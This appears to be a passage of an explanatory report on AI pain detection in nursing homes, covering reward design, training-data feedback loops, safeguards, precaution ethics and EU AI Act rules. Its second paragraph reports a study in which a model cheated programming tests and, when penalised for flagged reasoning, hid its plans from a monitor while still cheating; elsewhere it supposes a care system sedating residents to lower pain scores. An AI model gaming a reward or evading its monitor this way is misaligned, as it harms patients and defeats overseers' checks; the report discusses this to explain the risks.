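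In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on people's pulse measurements, which change when the body prepares for danger. With this reward, a program learning to drive in a simulator learned faster and had fewer collisions during training. The program could improve its reward only by driving differently, but a care system can also change the person whose pulse it reads. For instance, it could give a beta-blocker, which can slow the pulse without relieving suffering.

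A pain score could become less useful if a system chose treatments to lower it, because the score could fall while the pain remained. A monitor for a language model became less useful in a similar way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. A second model read its written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers also rewarded the model for reasoning that was not flagged, the plans largely disappeared from its reasoning, but the cheating continued.

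The Lille software had little room for this kind of failure because it controlled one drug, within fixed limits, by rules an anaesthetist could read. But a rising ANI still didn't prove that nociception had fallen, because remifentanil also acts directly on the heart. *Visceral Machines* and the language-model study concern programs with far more freedom, and a care system that could choose among drugs, doses and restraints would be more like those programs.

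### How treated patients mislead the next model

Hiding pain also corrupts the data that developers use to train later models. For example, a system might give a sedative that doesn't relieve pain to 100 residents with high scores, of whom 50 are in pain and 50 are frightened. If every score then drops below the alarm level, the records will show 100 successful treatments, even though 50 residents are still in pain.

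If developers label the recordings made after treatment "no pain", 50 of the 100 labels are wrong. Those 50 recordings all show a slack face or a slow pulse in someone who is in pain, so the next model learns to treat these signs as comfort. It will miss pain in sedated patients even when a different system chooses the treatment. Adding more data of the same kind would make the model more confident in this error without correcting it.

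The records also suggest that the sedative works for pain, since scores fell in everyone who had it, but some of that fall could be natural improvement. A home could separate these explanations by choosing at random between two acceptable first steps, such as repositioning a resident and giving paracetamol, and comparing the results. Developers could also exclude recordings made under sedation, but the next model would then have no training data from sedated patients and should not be used on them.

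### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Error it can reduce | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal baseline | Mistaking a person's usual face or pulse for pain | Hides pain that was present when the baseline was recorded |
| Independent signals | False alarms that affect one sensor | Misses pain that only one sensor detects |
| Abstaining when unsure | Confident mistakes about unusual cases | Leaves the person waiting for someone to decide |
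| Time-limited treatment trial | Continuing a drug that doesn't help | Takes repeated measurements and may let pain return |
| Outcomes the system doesn't control | Hiding pain instead of relieving it | Slow to change and affected by much besides pain |
| Human review | Mistakes that are obvious at the bedside | Takes staff time, and reviewers may simply accept the score |

In Lille, staff recorded each patient's resting heart rate and blood pressure a few days before surgery and counted a 20% rise from that baseline as a reaction. A baseline is easy to record before a planned operation, but a resident with dementia and an arthritic hip may have no pain-free day on which to record one. It would also need regular updating as her dementia advanced.

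Requiring two signals to agree gives less protection against false alarms when the same things cause errors in both. Suppose two tests each have 80% sensitivity and specificity, so an alarm from either multiplies the odds of pain by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If their errors are independent, both will flag 64% of people in pain and 4% of people without pain, so a joint alarm multiplies the odds by 16. But if all the false alarms come from fear, which raises both pulse and sweating, both tests will flag the same 20% of people without pain. A joint alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2, which makes it weaker evidence than an alarm from one test. Requiring both alarms also misses more people in pain.

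Among the artificial faces in pain, FaceReader failed to detect far more Black faces than White ones. If a system built on it abstained whenever it found no face, Black residents would probably have to rely on a carer more often than White residents. This is better than recording "no pain", provided that the carer comes.

A time-limited trial starts with a decision about what would count as success. For example, Mrs Novak's doctor could prescribe paracetamol for a week and stop it unless her MOBID-2 score during guided movement fell by three points. If she were scored only once before treatment and once after, a fall of that size could be measurement error, which alone can produce a difference of up to about 3.9 points. Averaging four scores on the drug and four off it would halve this to about 1.9 points, if the errors were independent. Averaging would not remove the bias of a nurse who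 expects the drug to work, so the person scoring should not know whether Mrs Novak is taking it.

Outcomes that the system doesn't control might include whether Mrs Novak walks to lunch, eats and stays awake, or what a dentist finds in her mouth. The Norwegian trial of stepwise pain treatment measured daily functioning and cognition, which gave some reassurance that a fall in agitation was not just sedation. In Lille, the patients' own ratings after waking provided a similar check. Such outcomes lose their value as a check once developers add them to the reward, because the system can then learn to produce them without relieving Mrs Novak's pain, for example by waking her at mealtimes.

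Human review is probably the most useful safeguard and the hardest for homes to staff. In the home where 15% are in pain, the scale in the example flags 43 of every 100 residents. Software that scored 100 residents three times a day would raise 129 alarms, and spending ten minutes on each would take 21.5 hours of staff time a day. Staff with that workload would soon approve treatments without reviewing them. A home could review far fewer cases if the software prompted a visit only when a resident's score was unusual for her, and if it was never allowed to start an opioid.

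### Precaution, overtreatment and neglect

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should take precautions when there is a realistic possibility that a being can suffer, without waiting for certainty. He thinks that when doctors make decisions about patients with lasting disorders of consciousness, they should assume these patients may have experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody seriously doubts that Mrs Novak can suffer, but the same reasoning applies when we are unsure whether she is suffering now.

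The history of surgery on newborns supports this. Until the 1980s, many babies had operations under a muscle-blocking drug with little or no pain relief, partly because doctors doubted that they felt pain. In 1987, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published a small randomised trial in premature babies. Those who also received the opioid fentanyl had smaller stress responses and fewer complications. The trial didn't prove that the other babies had felt pain, but withholding opioids turned out to be the greater risk even by ordinary medical standards.

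Birch wants precautions to be proportionate, doing enough to reduce the risk but no more than is reasonably necessary. Precaution therefore does not mean treating every possible pain with the strongest drug. Needless treatment also harms people who can't object to it. *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* warns that too much pain relief during surgery can destabilise the circulation and delay the removal of the breathing tube. Opioids can also affect breathing, as morphine did in the trial with premature babies.

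Doing nothing also harms people, and this harm is easier to overlook because nobody records a decision. A resident whose pain goes untreated may become agitated and receive a sedative, which makes the pain harder to see.

One way to express precaution is to give missed suffering more weight when setting the action threshold. With the invented values above, doubling that weight lowers the threshold for an opioid from 50% to 33%. A resident with a 21% chance of pain would qualify only if missed suffering had nearly four times its original weight. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger for a visit, a gentler way of dressing someone or a short trial of paracetamol than for an automatic opioid. It would be stronger for opioids too if the signs pointed to severe pain, or if the patient had a condition that is usually painful.

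### How EU law treats pain and emotion

The EU's AI Act regulates "emotion recognition" systems, which identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the face, voice or heartbeat. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" from this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, repeats the exclusion.

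The distinction between pain and emotion fits poorly with the evidence. IASP's definition of pain includes emotion, and fear and anger caused many of the false alarms for pain in the UK nursing homes. Recital 44 of the EU AI Act lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as reasons to distrust emotion recognition, but pain detection has the same three weaknesses.

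The definition depends on a system's purpose, so two products could use the same camera and produce the same alarms but face different rules. A company that sold its product as a pain detector would avoid the rules on emotion recognition. If the company described it more accurately, as a detector of distress that might be fear or pain, those rules would probably apply. That gives companies a reason to claim that their products detect pain more specifically than they do.

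Under the draft guidelines, a system's classification also doesn't depend on how much it does. A smartwatch that reads a user's mood and offers suggestions counts as high-risk. Software that detects a drowsy driver and stops the car doesn't count as emotion recognition, although other rules may cover it.

The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means the use of medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or systems that detect burnout or depression at work.

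The ban covers carers in a nursing home because it is their workplace, but it doesn't seem to cover residents. The guidelines allow a call centre to track customers' emotions but not its employees', and the same reasoning would allow a home to monitor a resident's distress as long as the system did not also infer her carers' feelings. The ban does protect pupils, so a school for children who can't speak could use a pain detector, but an anxiety detector would need to fit the medical or safety exception.

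*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, these dates apply.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition |
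| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

A pain detector can still come under the last of these as a medical device, depending on how EU device law classifies it. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, but kept medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

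Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.
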